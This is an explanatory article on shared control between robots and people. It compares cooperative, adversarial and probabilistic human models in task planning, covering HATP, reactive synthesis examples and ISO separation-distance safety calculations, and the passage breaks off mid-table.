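# Human-in-the-loop shared control: when a robot should treat a person as controllable and when as an uncertain environment

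## The modelling choice and the terms it is stated in

In human-in-the-loop shared control, a robot and a person work on a task together, and both affect how it goes. To plan its part, the robot needs a description of what the person may do, which researchers call a human model. Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues (2025) observe in *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* that most methods for computing a robot's behaviour from a formal task over-constrain either the robot or the person. Some methods require robot behaviour that succeeds whatever the person does. This leaves the person free but makes the robot overcautious, and often no such behaviour exists. Other methods assume full cooperation and compute a plan for both, which provably works as long as the person follows it exactly.

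The disagreement is about whether a robot's planner should treat a person as a controllable agent or an uncontrollable one. The planner chooses a controllable agent's actions and expects them to be carried out, but it can only predict, bound or respond to the actions of an uncontrollable agent. Few would dispute that people are in fact uncontrollable, and *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) starts from that fact. Its robot has to plan around a partner who leaves the shared workspace for a while to finish a subtask, and whose beliefs may diverge from the robot's. But this does not settle how to model people, because a robot working with a willing and well-briefed colleague may still do best by planning as if it could count on that colleague's next move.

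Shared control can couple a person and a robot loosely or tightly. At an assembly bench, a robot arm and a worker reach for the same tray of parts. Each moves independently and affects the other only through the parts. If the worker takes the bracket the arm was about to fetch, the arm has to do something else. The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) classes this as co-activity, in which the two often have separate tasks that serve a broader goal and must coordinate in space and time. A robotic wheelchair couples the two more tightly, because the user and the software jointly produce a single motion. The user pushes the joystick towards a doorway, and the software corrects the heading so the wheels clear the frame. One way to combine the two commands is to blend them with a coefficient between 0 and 1, where 0 gives the user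 full control and 1 gives the robot full control.

In both cases, neither the person nor the robot has sole control authority, which is how *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) characterises shared control. The paper also describes how too much automation reduces the person's agency, while too little can leave them unable to meet the demands of the task.

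### The interaction as a game

The bench is the easier case to formalise because objects on a table can be in only a limited number of places. The usual model is a two-player game with a finite set of states. Each state records where every object lies, what the robot's gripper holds, and whether it is the robot's or the person's turn. In a robot state, the robot picks an action, such as grasping a block or placing it somewhere. In a human state, the person picks an action, such as moving a block or leaving everything alone. The action determines the next state.

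A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's next action for every history of the interaction. The robot's strategy is $s$ and the person's is $t$. The person's strategy can be as simple as "always intervene", or it can depend on past events, as in "intervene once, then leave the blocks alone". Together, $s$ and $t$ determine a single sequence of states. The robot's cost, $\mathrm{Val}(s,t)$, is the total cost of its own actions along that sequence. The person's actions add nothing to this cost, and a sequence that never completes the task has infinite cost.

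*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) uses the turn-based game while acknowledging that the real interaction is continuous and that the person and robot may act at once. It uses turns because games with simultaneous moves are much harder to solve. In *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains*, Muvvala, Wells and colleagues (2024) represent the real interaction as a turn-based game by treating the robot's grasp and place actions as indivisible and letting the person interrupt any other action. They also assume that the person moves faster than the robot, so several human moves can fit between two robot moves.

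For a block-moving arm this seems a tolerable idealisation. It suits the wheelchair badly, because there both commands act at the same moment. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues therefore work with continuous dynamics,

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g_h(x)\,u_h + g_r(x)\,u_r,$$

where $x$ is the state of the system, $u_h$ the person's input and $u_r$ the robot's. The function $f$ describes how the system drifts without any input, and $g_h$ and $g_r$ describe how strongly each input pushes on it. The planner still has to assume something about $u_h$, so the modelling choice survives the change of formalism.

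### Three models and one operator

The robot controls $s$. The modelling choice concerns what to assume about $t$, and the main positions differ in a single operator.

| Model of the person | What the planner computes | What determines $t$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controllable agent | $\min_s \min_t \mathrm{Val}(s,t)$ | the planner itself |
| Adversary | $\min_s \max_t \mathrm{Val}(s,t)$ | an opponent who does the most damage possible against $s$ |
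| Random process | $\min_s \mathbb{E}_t[\mathrm{Val}(s,t)]$ | chance, with probabilities the planner knows |

With the double minimum, the planner solves for the robot's and the person's strategies together, so its solution includes instructions for the person. With the maximum, it looks for the robot strategy whose worst case is least bad. The word "adversary" can mislead, because the model does not require co-workers to be malicious. A colleague who wants the same block for something else can do by accident whatever an opponent could do on purpose, so a bound that covers the opponent also covers the colleague.

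Unlike the other two, the expectation requires probabilities for the person's behaviour, which usually have to come from earlier observations of people. If there is any chance that the person blocks the task permanently, the expected cost is also infinite. Planners for such tasks therefore often maximise the probability of completing the task instead of minimising the expected cost.

For any fixed $s$, the average over $t$ cannot be lower than the best case or higher than the worst. The three results in the table therefore always come in the same order, with the cooperative figure lowest and the adversarial figure highest. All three are calculated correctly, but the positions differ on which one the robot should act on.

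*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026), a survey of the field, describes current work that models people as adversaries, as collaborators and as agents with uncertain behaviour. Some approaches have no explicit human model and rely on feedback from the person during the task.

### Where the choice decides whether the robot acts

Together, the controllable and adversarial models give each state of the game two values. The cooperative value is the lowest cost at which the task can succeed from that state if the person helps as much as possible. The adversarial value is the lowest cost the robot can guarantee if the person obstructs as much as possible, and it is infinite if the robot cannot guarantee success.

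*Admissibility Over Winning* (Muvvala and Lahijanian, 2024) computes the cooperative and adversarial values with almost the same procedure. It starts by giving the value 0 to every state in which the task is complete and infinity to all the others, then updates the states in repeated sweeps. Each robot state receives the lowest sum, over the available actions, of the action's cost and the value of the state it leads to. The two computations differ only at the human states, which receive the lowest value among their successors if the person is assumed to be helpful and the highest if the person is assumed to be hostile. The values are final when a sweep changes none of them. Both versions run in time polynomial in the number of states.

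The two values divide the states into three regions:

- In the winning region the adversarial value is finite. The robot has a winning strategy, one that completes the task whatever the person does.
- In the pending region the adversarial value is infinite but the cooperative value is finite. The task can succeed with the person's cooperation, and the robot cannot guarantee it without.
- In the losing region both values are infinite, and no amount of goodwill helps.

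The cooperative value never exceeds the adversarial one, so every state falls into exactly one region.

In the winning region, all three models give the robot something to do and differ only in the value they assign to it. In the losing region, none of them helps. In the pending region, the human model determines whether the robot moves at all. Under the adversarial model, every strategy there has an infinite worst-case value, so minimizing the worst case gives the planner no basis for choosing among them. Software that searches for a winning strategy reports that none exists, and the robot stays still, which Muvvala and Lahijanian describe as the robot "giving up". Under the cooperative model, the planner finds a finite plan from the same state and the robot starts on it at once, but the plan makes no provision for a person who does something else. A probabilistic model at least lets the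 robot choose a strategy based on how likely the person's actions are.

Pending states are common, occurring in any workspace where the person can keep undoing the robot's work. In one of Muvvala and Lahijanian's test set-ups, the person could also move a block that the task needed beyond the arm's reach, and the robot could not get it back. The robot had no winning strategy from the start, although the task was possible with the person's help. Their remedy is admissibility, a weaker standard than winning, which rules out only strategies that some other strategy clearly improves on.

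### The arch game and its task

*Let's Collaborate* (Muvvala, Amorese and Lahijanian, 2022) gives a small example in which the models give different results. A robot arm has to build an arch from two supporting blocks with a green block on top. It can build on the side of the table near a person, who can reach the blocks there and move them, or on the far side, where the person cannot reach them but the work takes more energy. The robot starts out holding the green block and has to choose a side. The total energy it spends depends on what the person does.

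| Where the robot builds | Person leaves the blocks alone | Person intervenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near the person | 1 | 7 |
| Out of the person's reach | 5 | 5 |

The robot has an energy budget of 7, which covers every outcome in the table, and either choice ends with a finished arch whatever the person does. The start therefore lies in the winning region, and the only question in this game is how much energy the robot will use. If the person could reach both sides and keep removing blocks forever, the same start would be pending, and the question would become whether to act.

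"Build an arch" is too loose an instruction for a proof, and researchers in this field usually write tasks in temporal logic. This is ordinary logic ("and", "or", "not", "if") with added operators for time. The two that matter most are $F$, for "eventually", and $G$, for "always". Muvvala, Amorese and Lahijanian use a version for tasks that end after finitely many steps, and their arch task is

$$F(\text{top} \wedge \text{support}_1 \wedge \text{support}_2) \;\wedge\; G\big(\neg(\text{support}_1 \wedge \text{support}_2) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{top}\big),$$

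where "top" stands for "the green block is on top" and each "support" for "a block stands in this supporting position". The left half requires that at some point the whole arch stands. The right half requires that the green block is never on top while a support is missing.

The right half of the formula is a safety requirement, which means that something bad must never happen. The left half is a liveness requirement, which means that something good must eventually happen. This distinction recurs throughout the subject. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of an aircraft's control system, which must never be in take-off mode and landing mode at once (safety) and must eventually reach cruising altitude (liveness).

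People complicate liveness (making progress) far more than safety, at least in tasks like these. A robot can often stay safe by waiting, but waiting may keep it from finishing its task. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that the safest way for a self-driving car to join a motorway is to wait until no other vehicle is near, but on a busy road it may then never join. Another agent can also prevent progress without doing anything dangerous, and even without wanting to. Gitelson and colleagues imagine a person and a robot who both want to fill a diagonal of a three-by-three grid with blocks. If each insists on a different diagonal, they can block each other forever, so that neither finishes even though nothing unsafe happens.

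Software translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress on the task, and combines it with the game. Each state of the combined game records the layout of the table and how much of the task is done. The task is complete when the automaton reaches an accepting state. Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a strategy that provably meets such a specification against every behaviour the model allows the environment. The combined game grows quickly. The arch example above has a handful of states when drawn on paper, but the version that Muvvala, Amorese and Lahijanian built for a real robot arm had 48,843.

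### Chance and hidden facts

When the planner treats the person as a random process, the game becomes a Markov decision process (MDP), which has only one decision-maker. An MDP consists of states, actions, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. This distribution can account for the robot's own failures. In an arch example from the work on stochastic games, Muvvala and colleagues let the robot's attempt to grasp the blue block fail 10% of the time. The distribution can account for the person's moves in the same way.

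Muvvala and colleagues object to that second use because an MDP has only one agent with aims, so the person in it behaves mechanically. Their example is a robot playing noughts and crosses against someone who might be a beginner or a master. A fixed set of probabilities does not capture the opponent's attempt to win, and a pure worst-case model does not allow for blunders. Their stochastic games keep the person as a second player and add chance. The objection is weaker where people follow a routine and hardly react to the robot, and an MDP may be enough for planning in those cases.

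A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds facts that the robot cannot see. The robot keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state, updates it with each observation, and uses it to choose actions. In shared control, the hidden fact is often the person's goal. In the arch game, it might be whether this particular person means to leave the blocks alone, and seeing a hand move towards a block would shift the robot's belief. POMDPs take a lot of computation to solve, and Tumova and colleagues identify combining them with temporal-logic tasks as especially demanding.

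### What a guarantee assumes

When a person is part of the system, words like "guarantee" and "provably" apply only to a model, which includes assumptions about the person. Kress-Gazit and colleagues argue that verifying a complete human-robot system is unrealistic, because physical systems are uncertain and people are variable. They recommend stating the assumptions explicitly, so that designers can see where a guarantee ends and build systems that fail gracefully beyond that point. The usual technique is assume-guarantee reasoning, which proves that the system meets its specification if the person's behaviour satisfies a stated condition. The proof does not cover behaviour that violates the condition.

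Some synthesis methods build this into the robot's specification, which takes the form $\varphi_e \Rightarrow \varphi_g$. Here $\varphi_e$ collects the assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and $\varphi_g$ is the goal. An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so if the person breaks an assumption, the robot can satisfy the specification without achieving the goal.

Good assumptions about people are hard to find. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that one model can serve for every robot of a given type, but no model of a "typical" human exists. People also become less cautious as they get used to a machine, for instance by leaving less room around obstacles, so an assumption that was accurate when a system went into service can later become false.

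The controllable model assumes that the person follows the plan, and the random process assumes that the probabilities are right. The adversarial model assumes that the person makes only the moves someone wrote into the game. In manipulation tasks, designers have often also had to cap the total number of times the person may intervene, because otherwise the robot would have no winning strategy. Muvvala and colleagues, in their work on stochastic games, show that this cap can produce odd behaviour. If the cap is 30, the robot proceeds after the thirtieth intervention as though the person will never interfere again, even though thirty interventions are, if anything, a reason to expect another.

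## Planning for the person as well as the robot

Some tasks can be solved only if both the robot and the person contribute. Suppose a robot meets a person walking down the middle of a corridor that is just wide enough for the two to pass side by side. If the robot predicts that the person will keep walking straight and plans around them, it finds no way through. Khambhaita and Alami (2017), in *Viewing Robot Navigation in Human Environment as a Cooperative Activity*, use this case to argue that the robot should plan for the person too. If the plan has the person step to one side, which most people would do anyway, the two can pass.

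A less obvious argument for treating a person as controllable, domineering as that sounds, is that it gives the planner a direct way to take their effort into account. The games described so far count only the robot's energy. A planner that chooses the person's actions can also assign a penalty to each one and look for a plan that spares the person walking, waiting and lifting.

### How HATP builds a plan for two

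Researchers at LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse run by the French research organisation CNRS, have pursued both arguments for about two decades. *Planning Human Centered Robot Activities* (Montreuil, Clodic and Alami, 2007) describes their Human Aware Task Planner (HATP), which computes a single plan containing the robot's actions and the person's.

HATP uses hierarchical task networks (HTNs). An HTN planner starts from an abstract task, such as "serve a drink", and a library of recipes called methods. Each method applies to one abstract task under a stated precondition and replaces it with more specific subtasks. The planner keeps making replacements until only elementary actions remain. If no method works for a task, the planner backtracks and tries a different method for an earlier one. In *HATP*, Lallement, de Silva and Alami (2014) favour this approach for robots because experts can often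 write down how a job is done, and their instructions speed up the search. However, HATP finds the best plan only among those its recipes allow.

Each action in HATP includes the agent who will perform it, so the search for a plan also assigns actions to agents. The planner then splits the sequence into one stream of actions per agent and adds a causal link wherever one agent's action depends on another's. In an example from Lallement and colleagues, two cranes and a carrying robot move two containers between two locations, so the plan has three streams. The robot cannot leave until the first crane has loaded it, and the second crane cannot unload until the robot arrives. A geometric planner can also check that each action is physically possible, using a model of the human body for the person's actions.

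To choose between plans, HATP adds up two kinds of cost. Each agent has a cost for each action it can perform, which can depend on the context. If a person can do something but dislikes it, the designer makes that action expensive for them. Social rules describe patterns that plans should avoid, and each carries a penalty. The score of a plan $P$ is

$$S(P) = \sum_{a \in P} C(a) + \sum_{k \in V(P)} p_k,$$

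where $C(a)$ is the cost of action $a$ to whoever performs it, $V(P)$ is the set of violated social rules, and $p_k$ is the penalty for violating rule $k$. Lower scores are better.

Montreuil and colleagues define six kinds of rule. One discourages undesirable situations, such as the robot holding food and a cleaning product at the same time. Another discourages awkward sequences, such as the robot putting down an object that the person must immediately pick up. A third discourages poor ways of doing a task, such as putting something inside a piece of furniture when it could go on top. Two more penalise plans in which one agent does nearly everything and plans whose summary, as shown to the person, is complicated. The last penalises plans in which the two agents have to synchronise too often. Such plans are fragile, and Montreuil and colleagues expect them to make people feel locked into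 a machine.

A plan can balance effort without giving each agent the same number of tasks. Lallement and colleagues describe plans in which the person does many light tasks while the robot does a few heavy ones, so the person puts in much less effort overall.

### A drink on the sofa

In Montreuil and colleagues' worked example, Bob is at the sofa and wants a drink there. The glass is in a closed cupboard, the bottle is on the table, and the robot is at the door. To complete the task, Bob must have the glass and the bottle and be at the sofa. The social rules discourage leaving the cupboard open, putting the bottle on the sofa, and having the robot put something down for Bob to pick up straight away.

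As a made-up example, suppose that handing Bob the bottle has an action cost of 3 because the robot has to wait for his hand. Putting it on the sofa has an action cost of 1, and Bob picking it up adds another 1, so on action costs alone the planner would choose the sofa. But the sofa plan breaks two rules, and a penalty of 2 for each raises its total from 2 to 6, so the planner has the robot hand Bob the bottle.

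Montreuil and colleagues compared HATP in simulation with SHOP2, an established HTN planner, which they ran with action costs but no social penalties. In the best plan SHOP2 found in 30 seconds, Bob took a small part in several jobs without completing any, the agents often had to synchronise, and the robot left the bottle on the sofa. HATP explored all the possibilities in about 16.5 seconds. In its plan, Bob got the glass and the robot did almost all the work of bringing the bottle. When Bob announced this division of labour beforehand, HATP found the same plan in 3.9 seconds.

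This was one simulated scene, and the researchers themselves judged HATP's plan easier to follow. The timing result is easier to interpret because a person who commits to a role removes whole branches from the search. A smaller search matters on a real robot, where a timer may have to stop the search early, and in this example HATP found its best plans near the end of the search.

The robot also has to tell the person about the plan. Montreuil and colleagues want it to propose a plan and wait for approval. The proposal is a summary that leaves out each agent's individual steps. The person can approve part of it and let HATP work out the rest. *Some essential skills and their combination in an architecture* (2016) describes a later LAAS system in which the person can also refuse the plan and ask to do or avoid particular tasks. The robot then tries to compute a new plan that respects those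 wishes.

During execution, the robot performs its own stream of actions, tells the person which action is due, and checks whether the person has done it. If the person does something else, the robot can replan from the new situation. Favier, Shekhar and Alami observe in *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning* that planners of this kind rely heavily on replanning.

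### Corridors and doors

Khambhaita and Alami apply the same idea to movement. Their planner represents a path as an elastic band, a chain of positions with time intervals between them, which the software can bend and stretch. It gives one band to the robot and one to each person nearby, then adjusts them all together. With one person, it solves

$$\min_{B_R,\,B_H} \; \sum_a \gamma_a f_a(B_R) + \sum_b \gamma_b f_b(B_H) + \sum_c \gamma_c f_c(B_R, B_H),$$

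where $B_R$ is the robot's band and $B_H$ the person's. The terms $f_a$ penalise problems with the robot's path, such as passing too close to an obstacle, and the terms $f_b$ do the same for the person's path, including departures from a normal walking speed. The terms $f_c$ penalise bad combinations of the two. The weights $\gamma$ set the importance of each term. This is the double minimum of the controllable model, with paths in place of strategies.

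One of the combined terms penalises the robot for coming too close to the person, but it compares their positions only at the same moment, so the robot can still cross a spot that the person will reach a few seconds later. A second term applies when the predicted time to collision falls below a threshold (Khambhaita and Alami give 8 seconds as an example). It encourages the robot to move aside early, which they expect to make its intentions clear. A third discourages the two from heading straight at each other.

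The weights also determine who gives way. Khambhaita and Alami normally set them so that the robot gives way more than the person does. They also show the opposite setting, in which the robot plans for the person to get out of its way, but they call this rude and have never used it in the real world.

In one experiment by Khambhaita and Alami, a robot stopped near a door to let a person through. Robots with purely reactive planners also stop near people, but often because they can find no path. This robot had planned to wait while the person went through. The behaviour came from the planner's general costs, not from a programmed rule about doors.

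The person receives no instructions in these encounters. The path the robot computes for them is partly a prediction and partly a proposal, which the robot conveys through its own movement. In an open area, the robot planned to keep two people on the same side as it passed them, but they split up and walked past on either side of it, and the robot quickly changed its path.

These were demonstrations with people tracked by motion capture, and Khambhaita and Alami were still preparing a user study. The planner also needs an estimate of where each person is going. In a corridor it uses the far end, which is wrong for someone who wants to stop and talk to the robot. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) describes a later planner from the same line of work that still plans for people and the robot together.

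### The cooperative solution of the arch game

Muvvala and Lahijanian compute the cooperative value $W(s)$ by value iteration, the repeated sweeps described earlier. Once the values are final, every unfinished state satisfies

$$W(s) = \min_a \big[\,C(s,a) + W(s')\,\big],$$

where $C(s,a)$ is the cost of action $a$, zero for the person's actions, and $s'$ is the state it leads to. The minimum applies at both agents' states. The actions that achieve it at the robot's states form its part of the plan, and those at the person's states form theirs.

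The arch game is small enough to solve by hand, working backwards from the total energy for each outcome:

- If the robot builds near the person, the total is 1 if they leave the blocks alone and 7 if they intervene. The cooperative value is $\min(1,7) = 1$.
- If it builds out of reach, the total is 5 either way, so the value is $\min(5,5) = 5$.
- At the start, the robot chooses between these two values, and $\min(1,5) = 1$.

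In the solution, the robot builds near the person and the person leaves the blocks alone, at a calculated cost of 1. The intervention cost of 7 doesn't affect this result, so the plan and its calculated cost would be the same if an intervention cost 700.

The guarantee holds because each robot action along the plan lowers the value of the current state by exactly that action's cost, while the person's actions leave the value unchanged. In Muvvala and Lahijanian's game, the agents take turns and every robot action has a positive whole-number cost. The value therefore cannot keep falling forever, and the agents must reach a completed state when the robot's total cost equals the initial value.

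This proves that some pair of strategies, $s$ for the robot and $t$ for the person, gives $\mathrm{Val}(s,t) = 1$. If both agents follow these strategies, they complete the task with that value. The proof does not cover a person who departs from $t$, and it does not show that the person knows $t$. HATP's guarantee has the same form. The planner checks each action's preconditions as it builds the plan, so the plan completes the task if every agent performs its stream and the actions have the effects the designer described.

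### When people can be expected to follow the plan

Favier and colleagues describe HATP and related planners as assuming that the robot and the person have agreed on a joint task before planning begins. This assumption is often realistic in a factory. Capitanelli, Maratea and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Manipulation of Articulated Objects in Human-Robot Cooperation Scenarios* that shop-floor teams have a well-defined objective and usually little time to reach it. Some of the planners they survey fix the division of labour in advance. A trained worker with an agreed role has little reason to depart from the planned sequence, and some experiments suggest that workers will give up freedom for better team performance.

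Announcing the plan also resolves the deadlock over two diagonals in the grid game of Gitelson and colleagues, which goodwill alone cannot do. Either diagonal would work according to the cooperative calculation, but the robot cannot tell from it which one the person has in mind. The robot and the person have to agree on one, or one of them has to notice what the other is doing and adapt.

### Several good ways to do the job

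Without such an agreement, a plan for two can exclude sensible behaviour. Favier and colleagues give the example of a robot and a person cooking pasta. The robot turns on the stove, the person fetches the pasta from another room, and either can salt the water. The person can add the salt before or after this trip. If the shared plan fixes one order, the other becomes a deviation, even though it is just as good. Favier and colleagues think that seamless collaboration requires leaving people's behaviour unrestricted, and they work on HATP/EHDA, a later version of the planner that treats the person as uncontrollable. Gitelson and colleagues object more generally that computing a strategy for both agents achieves reliability by suppressing human autonomy.

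The usual reply is that the robot can negotiate first and replan later. Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues (2025) write in *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* that HATP cannot adapt online because it assumes the person will follow the plan. That is a fair description of the planner, but the system around it can call the planner again, so the shared plan is a default that the person can overrule. If the person salts the water early, the next plan leaves out that step.

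Newer systems are designed to make replanning less disruptive. The assembly planner in *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning* (2026) replans when a person intervenes, but keeps existing assignments wherever they remain feasible, so the robot does not reshuffle everything else when someone takes over one component. In Capitanelli and colleagues' system, a two-armed robot rotates the links of a jointed wooden object, a stand-in for a cable, and a person can change the object's shape at any time. Their survey also describes a system that instead communicates with a person who deviates from the plan to bring them back to it.

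However, replanning cannot recover the effort the robot has already used. In the arch game, the robot is committed to the near side by the time the person intervenes. Its best total from there is 7, compared with 5 if it had built out of reach from the start. Muvvala and colleagues saw a similar loss on a real robot arm. The robot began an arch near a person, who moved a support away, and then finished the arch out of reach. It used 6 units of energy, compared with 4 if it had built there from the start. The robot's strategy was not purely cooperative, because it guaranteed completion within an energy budget, but it took the same initial risk of building near the person. A purely cooperative plan does not include that guarantee.

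Replanning with the same model can also repeat the mistake. If the near side still has the lower minimum with the person's help, the planner sends the robot back there however often the person has intervened, because the double minimum does not account for past interventions. If the person can keep removing blocks, the robot may never finish. If the person moves an essential block to a place it cannot be brought back from, as was possible in one of Muvvala and Lahijanian's set-ups, the game enters the losing region and no new plan can complete the task.

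## Planning for anything the person might do

In *Efficient Symbolic Reactive Synthesis for Finite-Horizon Tasks*, He, Wells and colleagues (2019) work out the robot's responses before it starts, to avoid the dead ends that replanning can lead to. Their planner assumes nothing about what the person wants and looks for a winning strategy, meaning one that completes the task whatever the person does.

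The main attraction of this approach is that it needs no data about the person. A predictive model needs examples of people's behaviour, and Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* that people in a laboratory may act differently from people on a street. A learned model can miss behaviour that was absent from its training data, and even the best models make errors. A worst-case strategy cannot fail in this way, because it doesn't use the likelihood of each move. The same strategy covers a trained worker, a distracted visitor and a colleague who has grown careless since the robot arrived, as long as the game includes the moves they make. The person also doesn't have to know or follow the plan.

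### Working backwards from the finished task

*Reactive Synthesis For Finite Tasks Under Resource Constraints* (He, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2017) develops the method for robot arms and tests it on a cup-stacking task. The robot must build a pyramid with two cups at the base and one on top, and never place the top cup unless both base cups are there. A person may move any of the cups, up to five times in total. The robot has 3,000 units of energy.

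As in the arch game, software combines the task's automaton with a model of the table. The only addition is a counter in each state for the person's remaining moves.

The person has priority in this game, so the robot acts only when the person passes. This lets the person make several moves during a single robot action. It also covers the person and the robot both reaching for the same cup, since the strategy must work whoever gets there first.

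The algorithm works backwards from the finished pyramid in the same kind of repeated sweeps as before, with this update:

$$V(s) = \max\Big\{ \max_{a_h} V(a_h(s)),\;\; \min_{a_r} \big[\, C(s,a_r) + V(a_r(s)) \,\big] \Big\}.$$

Here $a_h(s)$ is the state that follows the person's action $a_h$, $a_r(s)$ is the state that follows the robot's action $a_r$, and $C(s,a_r)$ is the energy the robot's action takes. The first term is the most energy the robot could need if the person moves now, and the second is the least it needs if the person passes. The value of the state is the larger of the two, so it is the energy the robot needs in the worst case. The sweeps stop when the value of the starting state fits the energy budget or when the values stop changing. The algorithm also stores the robot's best action for each state, and this table is the robot's strategy.

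On the cup task, the computation took 21.97 seconds on average. While stacking, the robot only has to look up the current state in the table. In simulation, the robot completed the pyramid every time against random human moves. An undisturbed run used 400 units of energy. In another run, the person took away a base cup while the robot was bringing the top one. The robot put the cup it was holding into the gap, fetched the displaced cup for the top, and used 775 units in total. Both figures are far below the budget of 3,000 units because that budget has to cover five interventions at the worst possible moments.

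### How far the computation scales

With $L$ locations and $O$ objects, the number of possible layouts grows as $L^O$. Four blocks and eight locations give 4,096 layouts, and a fifth block raises this to 32,768. These counts leave out the gripper, the task and the person's remaining moves. A program that lists states one by one soon runs out of time or memory. In the 2019 comparison by He and colleagues, the earlier program hit a 500-second limit with three objects.

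Their remedy is the binary decision diagram, a compact graph that represents a whole set of states, so that one operation can update many states together. They solved a task with five objects in 219 seconds on average, and synthesised an arch-building strategy for a real robot arm in 24 seconds. The arch-building game had more than 2.8 million states, but the diagram for the strategy needed only 2,604 nodes. This version ignores energy use and checks only whether the robot can force success. Muvvala and Lahijanian (2023), in *Efficient Symbolic Approaches for Quantitative Reactive Synthesis with Finite Tasks*, added energy use back into the compact representation, and their method was still at least ten times as fast as listing the states. Both methods still face exponential growth as the number of objects increases.

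A strategy built for an adversary can still use a person's help, because it looks up the robot's next action from the current state of the table. It won't give up anything for the chance of getting help, though. In the run on the real arm, the person first helped by placing one of the arch's upper supports, and the robot made use of it. Later the person removed a support as the robot was reaching for the top block, and the robot put it back.

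In 2017, someone still had to supply the model of the table. He, Lahijanian and colleagues (2019) automated that step in *Automated Abstraction of Manipulation Domains for Cost-Based Reactive Synthesis*. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* still uses the adversarial model. It infers the robot's task from demonstrations, then computes strategies for that task against an adversarial environment.

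### The arch game against an adversary

The arch game takes three lines to solve:

- If the robot builds near the person, the worst case is $\max(1,7) = 7$.
- If it builds out of reach, the worst case is $\max(5,5) = 5$.
- At the start, the robot picks the lower of the two, and $\min(7,5) = 5$.

So the robot builds on the far side, at a guaranteed cost of 5. The cost of 1 when the person leaves the blocks alone does not affect this choice. The robot would choose the same way even if people intervened in only one job out of a thousand, and in the other 999 it would incur a cost of 5 when 1 was possible.

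Muvvala and colleagues call such behaviour "unfriendly" because the robot keeps away from the person whatever their intentions. Even *Synthesis for Robotics*, a summary of this research by one of its contributors, says that assuming the worst case is often too pessimistic. How much the pessimism matters depends on the consequences of an intervention. With the energy budget of 7, building near the person risks using only 2 extra units. If the budget were 6, an intervention there would prevent the robot from finishing within budget, so only building on the far side would guarantee an arch.

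### What a cap on interventions concedes

The arch game has a solution because the person cannot reach the far side, but in the cup-stacking task the person can reach everything. Suppose only the top cup is missing. The person takes away a base cup, the robot puts it back, and the person takes it away again. The algorithm can mark either the nearly finished pyramid or the damaged one as winning only after marking the other, so it marks neither and the search ends without a strategy.

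Limiting the number of moves the person can make removes this circularity. Once the person has no moves left, only the robot can act, so it can use ordinary planning. If the person has one move left, any move they make leads to a situation the algorithm has already solved, so it can solve the one-move case too. The algorithm continues in the same way up to five moves.

One of the formulations that He and colleagues tested in 2019 makes the concession easy to see. Its central part has the form

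$$(\varphi_{\text{cap}} \wedge \varphi_{\text{legal}}) \Rightarrow \varphi_{\text{goal}},$$

where the left side requires the person to stay within the cap and make only legal moves. The cap is one of the assumptions behind the guarantee, which lapses at the sixth intervention. The adversary in these planners is one who has agreed to stop.

This also weakens the claim that worst-case planning needs no data. The planner needs no probabilities, but somebody has to decide whether to cap interventions at five or fifty, and that is a judgement about people. A cautious designer can choose a high cap without adding much computing time. In the 2019 tests, raising the cap from 10 to 15 barely slowed the compact method, because four binary digits can store either number. Energy is a greater constraint, because a guaranteed energy budget has to cover every intervention the cap allows.

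### Keeping clear of the person's body

The worst-case model is much easier to justify for physical safety, partly because a collision can injure someone, whereas an intervention in the arch game wastes energy, and partly because the robot can usually stop, which works whatever the person does. The robot then has to calculate whether it can stop in time.

Engineers answer this with reachable sets. A reachable set contains every position the person could occupy at a given time, starting from where they are now. In the simplest version, a hand at position $p_0$ that moves no faster than $v$ will, after time $t$, be somewhere in the ball

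$$R(t) = \{\, p : \lVert p - p_0 \rVert \le v\,t \,\}.$$

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites ISO 13855, a standard on where to place protective devices, which sets speeds of 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2 for a reaching hand. At 2 metres per second, the hand could be anywhere within half a metre of where it started after a quarter of a second. This region grows with time, and the controller permits a motion only if the robot can stop before meeting it. The calculation must never underestimate the person's reach, because that could lead to an injury. Overestimating it is acceptable because it only slows the robot somewhat.

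Standards for industrial robots turn the same idea into a distance. The main one is ISO 10218, and ISO (2025) published the current edition of its second part, on robot applications and cells, in February 2025. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, describe how this edition absorbed material from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people. Under the method known as speed and separation monitoring, the gap between person and robot must always be at least the protective separation distance

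$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) explains the terms. $S_h$ is how far the person can move before the robot has stopped, $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while braking. $C$ allows for a body part that intrudes before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

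As an example, suppose a robot arm is moving towards a person at 1 metre per second, with the settings from *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026). The person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the system reacts in 0.15 seconds, and the arm brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, so braking takes 0.4 seconds. A single allowance of 0.25 metres replaces the last three terms.

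| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person's movement | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.4) | 0.88 |
| Robot before braking | 1 × 0.15 | 0.15 |
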